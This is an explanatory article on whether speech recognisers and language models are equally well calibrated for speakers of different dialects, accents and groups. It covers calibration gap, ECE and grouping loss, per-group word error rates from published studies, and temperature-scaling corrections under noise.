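# Uneven calibration across dialects, accents and speaker groups

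## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated for some speakers and not others?

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Speech recognisers (automatic speech recognition, or ASR, systems, which turn speech into text) and language models can both give a confidence score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that a word, answer or decision is correct. A recogniser is calibrated if 90% of the words it scores at 0.90 are right and the same agreement holds at every other score. The idea is older than both technologies; Glenn Brier proposed a way to check probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950. Researchers usually check calibration over all speakers together, which is called pooled calibration. A model can pass that check and still be overconfident for speakers of one dialect or accent.

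Suppose a clinic uses a speech recogniser to transcribe its telephone messages, and a receptionist plays back any word that scores below a review threshold of 0.85. One message reads "please move my appointment to the fifteenth", and every word scores 0.90, as did every word in the previous caller's message. The receptionist therefore plays back neither. But suppose the two callers speak different dialects, and the recogniser gets 92% of words with this score right for the dialect most common in its training data and 82% for the other. Words with the same score are then more likely to be wrong in one message than in the other.

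Commercial systems return scores in this form. Google Cloud's *Enable word-level confidence* shows the output for a short recording, "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge", with about 0.988 for "Brooklyn" and 0.969 for "old". It describes the number as a measure of accuracy, but Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*, a reference page for programmers, calls it an estimate that is "not guaranteed to be accurate" and adds that 0.0 means the system set no score. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI provides the probabilities behind some of its transcription models' output so that users can judge the model's confidence.

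### How a speech recogniser arrives at a score

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the design behind Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The system first reduces the sound to one set of measurements for every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder turns these into a shorter sequence of vectors. Another network, the decoder, then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using both the encoder's output and the text it has already written, so its choice depends partly on which words tend to follow which, as in a language model.

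At step $t$ the decoder computes a raw score $s_t[v]$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, which has 51,865 entries in the version of Whisper that Huo, Zhang and Tang studied in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025). A function called softmax turns these raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the confidence in the chosen token $y_t$ is its share:

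$$c(y_t) = \frac{\exp(s_t[y_t])}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(s_t[v])}$$

People read words, so a system has to combine its token scores into a word score. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) lists the mean, minimum, maximum and product as options, and uses the mean. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.81, the mean is 0.90, the minimum 0.81, the maximum 0.99 and the product about 0.80. Two systems with the same token probabilities could therefore score the same word 0.90 and 0.80. The same word can also split into tokens in more than one way, so a word can be right even when its tokens don't match those of the correct answer. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem.

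A recogniser produces these numbers to choose text, and nothing in the procedure forces them to match the rate of correct words. Softmax scores tend to be too high, as Huo and colleagues note, but they can also be too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the one with the best total score. Jia and Van hamme point out that the winning transcript may contain a token that ranked only second at its own step. Such a token can have a probability of at most one half, even if the finished sentence leaves little doubt that it is correct. Some developers therefore train an extra model just to produce confidence scores. Jia and Van hamme built a very small one that uses the scores and ranks from the beam search. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, instead fine-tuned Whisper itself to take a recording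 with its transcript and return a score for each word.

No method of this kind covers words that the recogniser leaves out, because a word missing from the output has no score.

### How a language model's confidence comes to light

A language model also writes token by token, so one can calculate its confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this gives long answers low scores, so the usual measure is the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$. Alternatively, one can ask the model to state its confidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) add a third signal, the hedges and refusals in the model's prose. They point out that ordinary users see only the text, so they act on the confidence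 the model states or implies.

Token scores and stated scores can disagree widely. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models to answer questions from four sets, giving 20 combinations of model and question set, and to state the probability, from 0 to 1, that each answer was right. They then held each answer fixed and computed its token score after different pieces of preceding text. After the bare question, the token score averaged 0.149 and fell below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and exceeded accuracy in all 20. The same answers therefore looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the preceding text, and in 8 combinations changing that text reversed which kind of score looked better calibrated. Anyone who compares a model's confidence across two dialects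 has to keep the rest of the prompt the same, or the prompt may account for some of the difference.

There is some evidence that a model's stated confidence leaves out information the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, but that the direction in their activations that governs stated confidence is almost at right angles to that signal (cosine similarity below 0.04).

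### Three measures

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy. One aligns the output with a reference transcript, which is a human transcript of the same recording, and counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$. With $N_{\text{ref}}$ words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which a recogniser turned "left the portable phone upstairs" into "love to portable form of stores". The reference transcript of the full utterance has 13 words, and the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the word error rate (WER) is 10/13, or 76.9%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

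Calibration figures cover only the words in the output, because only those have scores. In the telephone example, six of the 15 output words are right, so accuracy for this purpose is 40%, although subtracting the WER from 100% would give 23%. The missing word, "phone", counts in the WER but not in the calibration figures.

The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. For $N$ output words with confidence scores $c_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong,

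$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. If the 15 words in the telephone example had an average confidence of 0.70, the gap would be 0.70 − 0.40, or 30 percentage points.

A model can have a gap of zero and still be badly off, because it may be overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. One sorts the outputs into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence within each bin $B_m$, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it:

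$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a recogniser assigns 95% confidence to 500 words and gets 90% of them right, then assigns 65% confidence to another 500 and gets 70% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the gap between them is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is still 5 points, because confidence differs from accuracy by 5 points in each set.

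ECE has a blind spot of its own. The absolute value throws away the sign, so, as Huo and colleagues observe, ECE cannot tell overconfidence from underconfidence. For someone deciding whether to trust a transcript the two are very different, since one lets errors through and the other wastes time, and this is why a comparison of speaker groups needs the signed gap as well. ECE is also an average that the common cases dominate. On a standard set of audiobook recordings, Jia and Van hamme measured an ECE of 1.67% for a recogniser's raw word scores, while in the worst bin confidence and accuracy differed by 17.91%. Few words fell in that bin, so it hardly moved the total. (The estimate also shifts with the choice of bins and the number of words, which is a real nuisance when a speaker group is small.)

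### Accuracy, ranking ability and calibration

People often confuse accuracy, ranking ability and calibration. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Ranking ability is how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Three invented recognisers show how far accuracy, ranking ability and calibration can diverge.

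| Recogniser | How it scores its words | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 for every word | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Inflated | 0.99 for each right word, 0.95 for each wrong one | 90% | 1.00 | +8.6 points |
| Weak | 0.90 for half its words (90% of them right), 0.10 for the rest (10% right) | 50% | 0.90 | 0 |

Flat, which follows an example in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find its errors. Inflated is the most accurate and ranks every correct word above every error, but all its errors have a score of 0.95, so reviewing words that score below 0.90 would catch none of them. Weak gets half its words wrong but is calibrated, and its scores would be a good guide to which words to check. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. A good AUROC therefore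 doesn't show that words with a score of 0.90 are correct 90% of the time.

In real systems too, accuracy can fall without calibration getting much worse. Huo and colleagues tested Whisper on 400 sentences with increasing noise. Its word error rate began to climb quickly once the noise was louder than the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio below 0 decibels). Calibration stayed fairly steady until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels, so confidence scores fell roughly in step with accuracy up to that point, but not beyond it. Between −18 and −5 decibels, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7.

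A recogniser that mishears one group of speakers more often than others can still be calibrated for that group. If it gets 82% of the group's words right and gives them an average confidence of 0.82, its accuracy is unequal across groups, but its calibration gap for this group is zero. If it gets 82% right with an average confidence of 0.90, the group gets both worse transcripts and confidence scores that overstate their accuracy. A table of word error rates cannot distinguish these cases.

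### Errors that cancel in the pool

In the clinic example, we collect 1,000 words that the recogniser scored at 0.90. Callers from group A spoke 800 of them and callers from group B spoke 200.

| Group | Words scored 0.90 | Right | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 736 | 92% | −2 points |
| B | 200 | 164 | 82% | +8 points |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

The recogniser is calibrated over the two groups combined, but not over either group alone. A score of 0.90 implies 80 errors among A's words and 20 among B's, but the actual counts are 64 and 36. Group A has 16 fewer errors than the score implies and group B has 16 more, so the differences cancel when the groups are pooled. At the same score, a word from a B speaker is more than twice as likely to be wrong as a word from an A speaker (18% against 8%).

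The arithmetic is general. The pooled gap is the average of the group gaps, weighted by each group's share of the words:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{pool}} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\text{gap}_g = 0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0$$

ECE does not reveal the problem here. All 1,000 words have the same score, so they fall in one bin, and the bin's accuracy matches its confidence, which makes the ECE zero as well.

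The weights depend on the callers, so they can change even if the recogniser doesn't. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of words, accuracy would be 87% and pooled overconfidence would be 3 points. If B supplied four words in five, overconfidence would be 6 points. If a developer tests on the first mixture and sells to a clinic with the last, the developer's arithmetic is correct, but the clinic's recogniser will still be wrong on 16% of the words it scores at 0.90.

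Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, treat this as a general weakness of calibration. In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it, but the group could consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. This hidden spread is called grouping loss. Its squared-error form is the average squared distance between each item's true probability of being right and the average for all items with the same score. In the clinic it is at least $0.8 \times 0.02^2 + 0.2 \times 0.08^2 = 0.0016$, which corresponds to a typical distance of 4 percentage points. This is a lower bound because speakers also differ within A and within B. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing image and language models, notably when the data differed from the training data, and a dialect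 that is scarce in the training data plausibly puts a recogniser in that position. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports grouping loss in language models' answers to factual questions, with worse confidence scores for little-known subjects and for people of Asian origin. The questions were about these people, so the finding does not directly concern speakers or users.

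Few developers publish figures that would reveal uneven calibration across speaker groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent language model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, even for all speakers combined.

### Dialect, accent and speaker group

Real groups are harder to name than groups A and B in the example. Linguists usually use "accent" for differences in pronunciation and "dialect" for differences that also include grammar and vocabulary. African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak and which has consistent grammatical rules, is a dialect in this sense. A person from Glasgow who reads a standard English text aloud has a Glaswegian accent but uses the text's grammar and vocabulary. "Speaker group" is a broader term for any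 set of people whom an evaluator groups together, whether by dialect, accent, first language, ethnicity, age or gender.

People usually use "accent" to describe how others speak. In *Everyone has an accent*, Markl and Lai draw on the linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha, who argued that the word "implicitly presupposes a baseline" against which listeners hear some sound patterns as deviant and others as unremarkable. The baseline is normally the speech of people with status, such as Received Pronunciation, the accent of the English upper class and its private schools, though it is as much an accent as Scouse.

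The way speakers are grouped affects how well calibrated a model appears. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, reviewed 22 papers from 2022 that dealt with speech recognition or related technology and mentioned accent or dialect. None defined either term, and more than a quarter treated accent as something that some people lack. Eight divided speakers into "native" and "non-native", sometimes naming only one group and implying the other. A "non-native" group may contain speakers of Tamil, Mandarin, Arabic and Persian, whose English differs in different ways, and a recogniser could be overconfident for some of them and underconfident for others. Measuring calibration across the whole group could then hide these errors, as pooling A and B did. Splitting the groups further helps only up to a point, since nobody can guarantee correct probabilities for each individual. One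 compromise is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once, including groups that overlap.

Prinos and colleagues also point out that how marked an accent seems depends on the listener as well as the speaker. This affects every figure of this kind, because the person who writes the reference transcript is a listener too. If that person is unfamiliar with a dialect and mishears a word that the recogniser got right, the word counts as an error, and the recogniser will look more overconfident for that dialect than it is.

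## How much does speech recognition accuracy differ between speaker groups?

Speech recognition accuracy often differs greatly between speaker groups, with most of the evidence reported as word error rates. A recogniser that is less accurate for one group will be more overconfident for that group unless its confidence is correspondingly lower.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known comparison, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), whose speakers use African American English (AAE) to varying degrees. They lived in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, in Washington, DC, and in Rochester, New York. The interviews with white speakers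 came from a similar collection made in California. The study matched 2,141 clips of 73 Black speakers with 2,141 clips of 42 white speakers by age, gender and clip length.

The average WER across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the best system overall, with 27% and 15%, and Apple the worst, with 45% and 23%. The disparity was even larger for very bad transcripts, with an average WER above 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. Black men had the highest average WER, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

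These differences could come from what people said or from how it sounded. To check the wording, Koenecke and colleagues ran the human transcripts through three public language models, including GPT-2, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. Some African American English grammar was harder for the models to predict. GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". But on average, the Black speakers' words were easier to predict, with a GPT-2 perplexity of 45 against 55 for the white speakers, probably in part because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

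Koenecke and colleagues then found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word. The average WER on these phrases across the five systems was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Because the ratio was still about two to one when the words were identical, they attributed the gap to pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar. They named a shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data as the likely cause.

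*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference when it tested recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients in home healthcare. Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to a 2026 review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

### Systems released since 2021

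Recognisers have improved much since 2020, but their accuracy still differs widely between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they took the accent with the highest average WER and subtracted the WER for a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 points (Irish against southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese against mainstream US English, in readings from *The Little Prince*).

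The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, even the system that did best on Vietnamese English had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap grew again with each of the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. Some newer systems were also far worse than older ones on particular accents. The largest decline in accuracy came with Meta's MMS, released in 2023, whose WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model's on one set of sentences. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, not to improve on Whisper's English, so this comparison is partly between systems built for different purposes.

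These data support little more than the conclusion that the gaps do not reliably shrink. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a slow improvement. Choosing the worst accent in each dataset also makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent. But Metzger and colleagues point to a reason why progress might be uneven. The developers' technical reports describe 61 evaluations on English datasets, and only 12 of these used data chosen with accent diversity in mind. A developer who tests mostly on mainstream US English may not notice when accuracy gets worse for Nkore English.

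In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures for recent models. They ran nine models on about 43,000 recordings. About 26,000 of these came from Fair-Speech, a dataset in which Americans of different ethnicities read the same prompted sentences, so differences in wording cannot explain the results. Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups in all nine models. The table shows five of the models.

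| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Whisper-large-v3 had the smallest gap between Black and white speakers, with error rates of 10.25% and 9.42%. It was the only one of the nine models whose 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was more accurate for both groups, with error rates of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Its gap was still about seven times as wide, because its advantage over Whisper-large-v3 was much larger for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error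 rate along with any measure of the gap.

We also can't infer much about other groups from the small gap in Whisper-large-v3. Its WER for Asian speakers was only 3.3%, and white speakers had the second-highest rate of the seven groups. Age might partly explain this. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). If the white speakers in Fair-Speech were older than the others, that would raise their error rate with Whisper and lower it with Qwen.

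The ranking of the two models reverses on accents. Ginjala and colleagues also used recordings from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection in which speakers report their own accents. Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 19.0% for Indian accents and 7.5% for US accents, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 7.8% and 5.8%. The smaller Whisper-medium did better than Whisper-large-v3 on Indian accents, at 13.2%. About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian accents were words that nobody had said, many of them in loops that repeated the same phrase. It also made up plausible text, such as "go and see what happens" for "grow sea monkeys". Invented words matter for calibration because they are always wrong but still have confidence scores, which omitted words do not.

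### Second-language speakers

A large share of the world's English speakers learned it as a second language. In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and concluded that the relative gap in word error rate between first- and second-language speakers widens as models improve. The error rate for second-language speakers was 244% higher than for first-language speakers with the smallest Whisper model, and 504% higher with Whisper-medium.

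As Whisper models get larger, the error gap between speaker groups can grow as a ratio but shrink in percentage points. Roll and Graham tested them on datasets including the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same paragraph. The smallest model had a WER of 3.6% for first-language speakers and 11.9% for second-language speakers, while Whisper-medium had 1.0% and 4.6%. The ratio rose from 3.3 to 4.6, but the difference fell from 8.3 points to 3.6. Both are legitimate ways to describe inequality, but the difference in points is the relevant one for calibration, because the calibration gap is also a difference in points. The larger model's confidence has to fall less between first-language and second-language speakers to match its accuracy.

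Accuracy also varies among second-language speakers. NVIDIA's Canary-1B had a WER of about 10% for people whose first language is tonal (pitch distinguishes words, as in Mandarin or Vietnamese) and about 5.5% for those whose first language uses stress instead. The gap between first- and second-language speakers depends on the dataset too. Some of the second-language recordings come from learners in spoken assessments, which are harder to transcribe than sentences read in a laboratory. On Common Voice, most models did about equally well for both groups.

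### Beyond English

Differences between dialects can be much larger in other languages. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed short clips to eleven current systems in October and November 2026, including services from OpenAI, Google and Meta. On Emirati Arabic, the WER ranged from 48.8% to 61.8%. Each system had a WER of 50% or more on 50–75% of the Emirati clips and 15–35% of the Saudi clips. Error rates this high were not common on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and news.

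Each set had only 20 clips, and the sets came from different collections, so recording conditions may account for part of the difference. Arabic dialects also have no standard spelling, so a word that a system recognises correctly can be counted as an error if its spelling differs from the reference transcript. Still, 14 of the 20 Emirati clips had a WER above 30% with each of the eleven systems, so a user could not have avoided the problem by switching between them.

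*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 162 recordings of interviews between patients and clinicians at a psychiatric and neurological hospital in India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a word error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada, a language of southern India. Whisper-large-v3's rates were 47%, 72% and 99%. Google's dedicated speech service left out about 84% of the words in Kannada, and confidence scores could not have flagged those omissions.

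Kumar and colleagues used Sarvam, an Indian system, to compare groups of speakers because it was the most accurate of the systems that gave a time for each word. Its median word error rate was 56.75% for patients and 50.45% for clinicians. The rate was higher for patients in all three languages, but there were only seven clinicians, so a few voices could account for much of the difference.

Sarvam's WER was 43% for patients without a degree and 38% for graduates, but this gap partly reflects the language of the interviews. Most of the graduates' interviews were in English, while most of the other patients' were in Hindi or Kannada, where the system does worse. Within English, the two groups' WERs were nearly the same (31.9% for patients without a degree, 32.8% for graduates). The gap was about 2 points in Hindi and 5 in Kannada, both smaller than the pooled gap of nearly 6 points.

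### How much of the gap comes from the recordings?

Recording quality may also confound the CORAAL results. Interviewers recorded the Princeville speakers on cassette in 2004 and used digital devices at all the other sites. Princeville also had the highest median WER in the study by Koenecke and colleagues, at 38%, compared with 31% in Washington, 20% in Rochester, and 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. Princeville's speakers also used the most AAE features per word, so poor sound and a strong dialect coincide there. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, treats this as a general hazard, in which the recording channel acts as a proxy for a demographic group.

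Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, used a documentary film about Princeville to separate the effect of sound quality from that of dialect. The film contains interviews with Black residents, recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's word error rate was 56% on the CORAAL recordings from Princeville but 29% on 316 utterances from the film. At two CORAAL sites in Georgia, where the recordings were digital, it was between 25% and 27%. Sound quality therefore probably explains much of the extra error in Princeville, though the film has different speakers, and its makers may have picked the clearest passages.

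Li and colleagues had no white speakers to compare, so their results don't show how much of the difference between Black and white speakers comes from the recordings. In the 2020 figures, weighting each site's median WER by its number of speakers gives a rough gap between Black and white speakers of about 15 points with Princeville and 12 points without it. Leaving out Princeville removes the cassettes, but also the speakers with the strongest dialect, so the tape alone probably accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. Differences between the digital recordings in California and those in the east could still contribute. The test on identical phrases rules out wording as the cause, but not the recordings, because the phrases came from the same tapes and files.

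A better control is to record both groups in the same way and place. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, with speakers from Washington State who read words from a list inside a fixed sentence. Across four commercial systems tested in 2022, the average WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was 10 points with Apple and Google, 2 with Amazon and zero with IBM. Each group had only four speakers, and reading from a list brings out less dialect than conversation does, so 5 points is not a reliable estimate of the gap's true size. But the results suggest a gap remains when the recordings are alike, and Fair-Speech also suggests this on a much larger scale.

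### From accuracy to calibration

What these error rates mean for calibration depends on confidence as well. Write $\bar{c}$ for a group's mean confidence and $a$ for its accuracy, with subscripts for Black (B) and white (W) speakers. The difference between their calibration gaps is then

$$\text{gap}_B - \text{gap}_W = (\bar{c}_B - \bar{c}_W) + (a_W - a_B)$$

The studies above measure something close to the last term, the difference in accuracy. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on Fair-Speech, this difference is about 5.7 points, with accuracy approximated as 100% minus the WER. If the model's mean confidence were the same for both groups, it would be 5.7 points more overconfident for Black speakers. If its confidence were 5.7 points lower for Black speakers, the two calibration gaps would be equal, and if it were 10 points lower, the model would be more overconfident for white speakers. The calibration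 gaps can also differ when accuracy is nearly equal. Whisper-large-v3 makes almost as many errors for white speakers as for Black speakers, but if it were 5 points more confident for one group, the gaps would differ by 4 to 6 points.

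## Does a speech recogniser's confidence fall when it mishears a group more often?

Confidence probably falls, but nobody has shown whether it falls enough to match the higher error rate. No study of any size appears to report a speech recogniser's calibration error by accent or dialect. Lin and colleagues discuss calibration by group in their survey of speech fairness, but their examples are systems that detect voice disorders, depression and anxiety. *Advancing African-Accented Speech Recognition* (2023) tracks which African accents turn up among the 2,000 recordings that a model is most uncertain about, but it does this to choose training data, and uncertainty alone does not show whether a model is well calibrated.

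The gap in the research is odd, because the model and data needed to fill it are available. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone can read its token probabilities, and Fair-Speech and Common Voice include transcripts and information about the speakers.

For calibration to be even across groups, a recogniser's average confidence has to fall by as much as its accuracy does, so lower confidence for one group is not enough. If accuracy were 15 points lower for one group than for another but confidence only 5 points lower, the recogniser would be 10 points more overconfident for that group. The indirect evidence comes from unfamiliar languages, noise and children's speech, and much of it covers only confidence or only accuracy.

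### Languages with little training data

Whisper's training data contain thousands of hours of some languages and a few dozen of others, so a comparison of languages gives some idea of how its confidence responds to unfamiliar speech. Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond WER*, ran Whisper-large-v2 on about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages, from German (13,344 hours of training data) to Basque (21 hours). They let the model write its transcript, then went through the transcript again token by token and recorded the 50 most probable candidates at each step. Their confidence figure is the average probability of the tokens that the model chose. They also calculated entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates:

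$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{50} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1. Entropy is 0 bits when one candidate has all the probability, 1 bit when two share it equally and about 5.6 bits when all 50 do.

In languages with fewer training hours, Whisper's confidence was lower, and its entropy and word error rate were higher, so its confidence does respond to unfamiliar speech. But Liang and colleagues did not measure calibration, because they did not compare the probability of the chosen tokens with the share of those tokens that were right. Confidence and accuracy could both fall as training hours decrease, with accuracy falling three times as fast, as in the example above. Subtracting their confidence figures from their error rates would not measure calibration either, because the error rates count missing words and the confidence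 figures are averages over tokens.

The choice of languages also removes the cases where confident errors seem most likely. Liang and colleagues told Whisper which language to expect and left out languages with a word error rate above 60%. In trial runs on some of the excluded languages, including Uzbek and Swahili, Whisper often mistook the speech for another language. Even in the remaining languages, it sometimes wrote a fluent phrase that nobody had said. For example, it transcribed a Turkish phrase beginning "Silahlar" ("weapons") as "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you").

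In *Probing Whisper Predictions for French, English and Persian Transcriptions*, Ballier, Burin and colleagues compared Whisper's probabilities with its accuracy, but in only three languages. They used 56 minutes of English conversation, 55 minutes of French conversation and 120 Persian sentences read by two women from Tehran. By their count, Whisper's training data include about 563,000 hours of English, 9,752 of French and 24 of Persian. Calibration error was largest for Persian and smallest for English, and it fell almost linearly as the logarithm of the training hours rose (adjusted R² of 0.99).

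A straight line through three points is weak evidence, and the Persian recordings differ from the others in more than language. But the Persian speakers were reading aloud, which is usually easier to transcribe than conversation, so that difference should have favoured Persian.

A bigger problem is that the direction of the error is unclear. Ballier and colleagues call Whisper overconfident in Persian and French because its curves lie well above the diagonal on their plot. But they describe the plot as having probability on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so a curve above the diagonal would mean that the model is right more often than its scores imply, which is underconfidence. Either the description of the axes or the interpretation must be wrong, and the expected calibration error (ECE) can't show which because it measures only the size of the miscalibration.

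In the same work, Whisper's success rate on identical Persian sentences was 95% for one woman and 55% for the other, and its calibration curves also differed between them. The result shows how much individuals can differ within one language and one city, but two people can't represent two groups.

Even a clear result on languages would apply only partly to dialects. Whisper's training data contain little Basque, so its decoder is weak at predicting the next Basque word. An unfamiliar accent of English has new sounds, but the decoder still has a great deal of information about English word order. It may therefore give a high probability to a fluent English phrase even when the audio barely supports it. If so, confidence would fall less for an unfamiliar accent of English than for an unfamiliar language.

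### Noise, and an attempt to correct for it

The clearest measurements of overconfidence in a recogniser come from noisy recordings. Huo and colleagues made a wordless noise with the average spectrum and rhythm of speech, and mixed it with the same 400 sentences at each of 29 levels. They counted confident errors, which are tokens that Whisper got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.7. The table gives the results before and after a correction they designed.

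| Speech relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 decibels | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Before the correction, confident errors made up about 5% of all tokens in the three quieter bands and 8% to 22% in the louder ones. If unfamiliar accents acted like moderate noise, they might be of little concern.

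The correction relies on temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$c_T(y) = \frac{\exp(s[y]/T)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(s[v]/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the transcript stays the same. For example, a temperature of 2 changes two candidates' probabilities from 0.95 and 0.05 to about 0.81 and 0.19. Huo and colleagues applied this only to tokens that a small classifier flagged as likely confident errors. The classifier uses the token itself, the probabilities of its main competitors and a summary of the first three seconds of sound. A small network then sets a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, so the correction can lower confidence but never raise it.

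Across noise levels from −18 to −5 decibels, the correction cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6% of tokens. Using one temperature for every token at a given noise level only reduced ECE to 0.082. But between −5 and 0 decibels, where Whisper had been fairly well calibrated, the selective correction doubled the ECE. This is probably because the classifier flagged about 70% of the confident errors, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were confident errors. Many of the others were presumably right, and the correction lowered their scores too.

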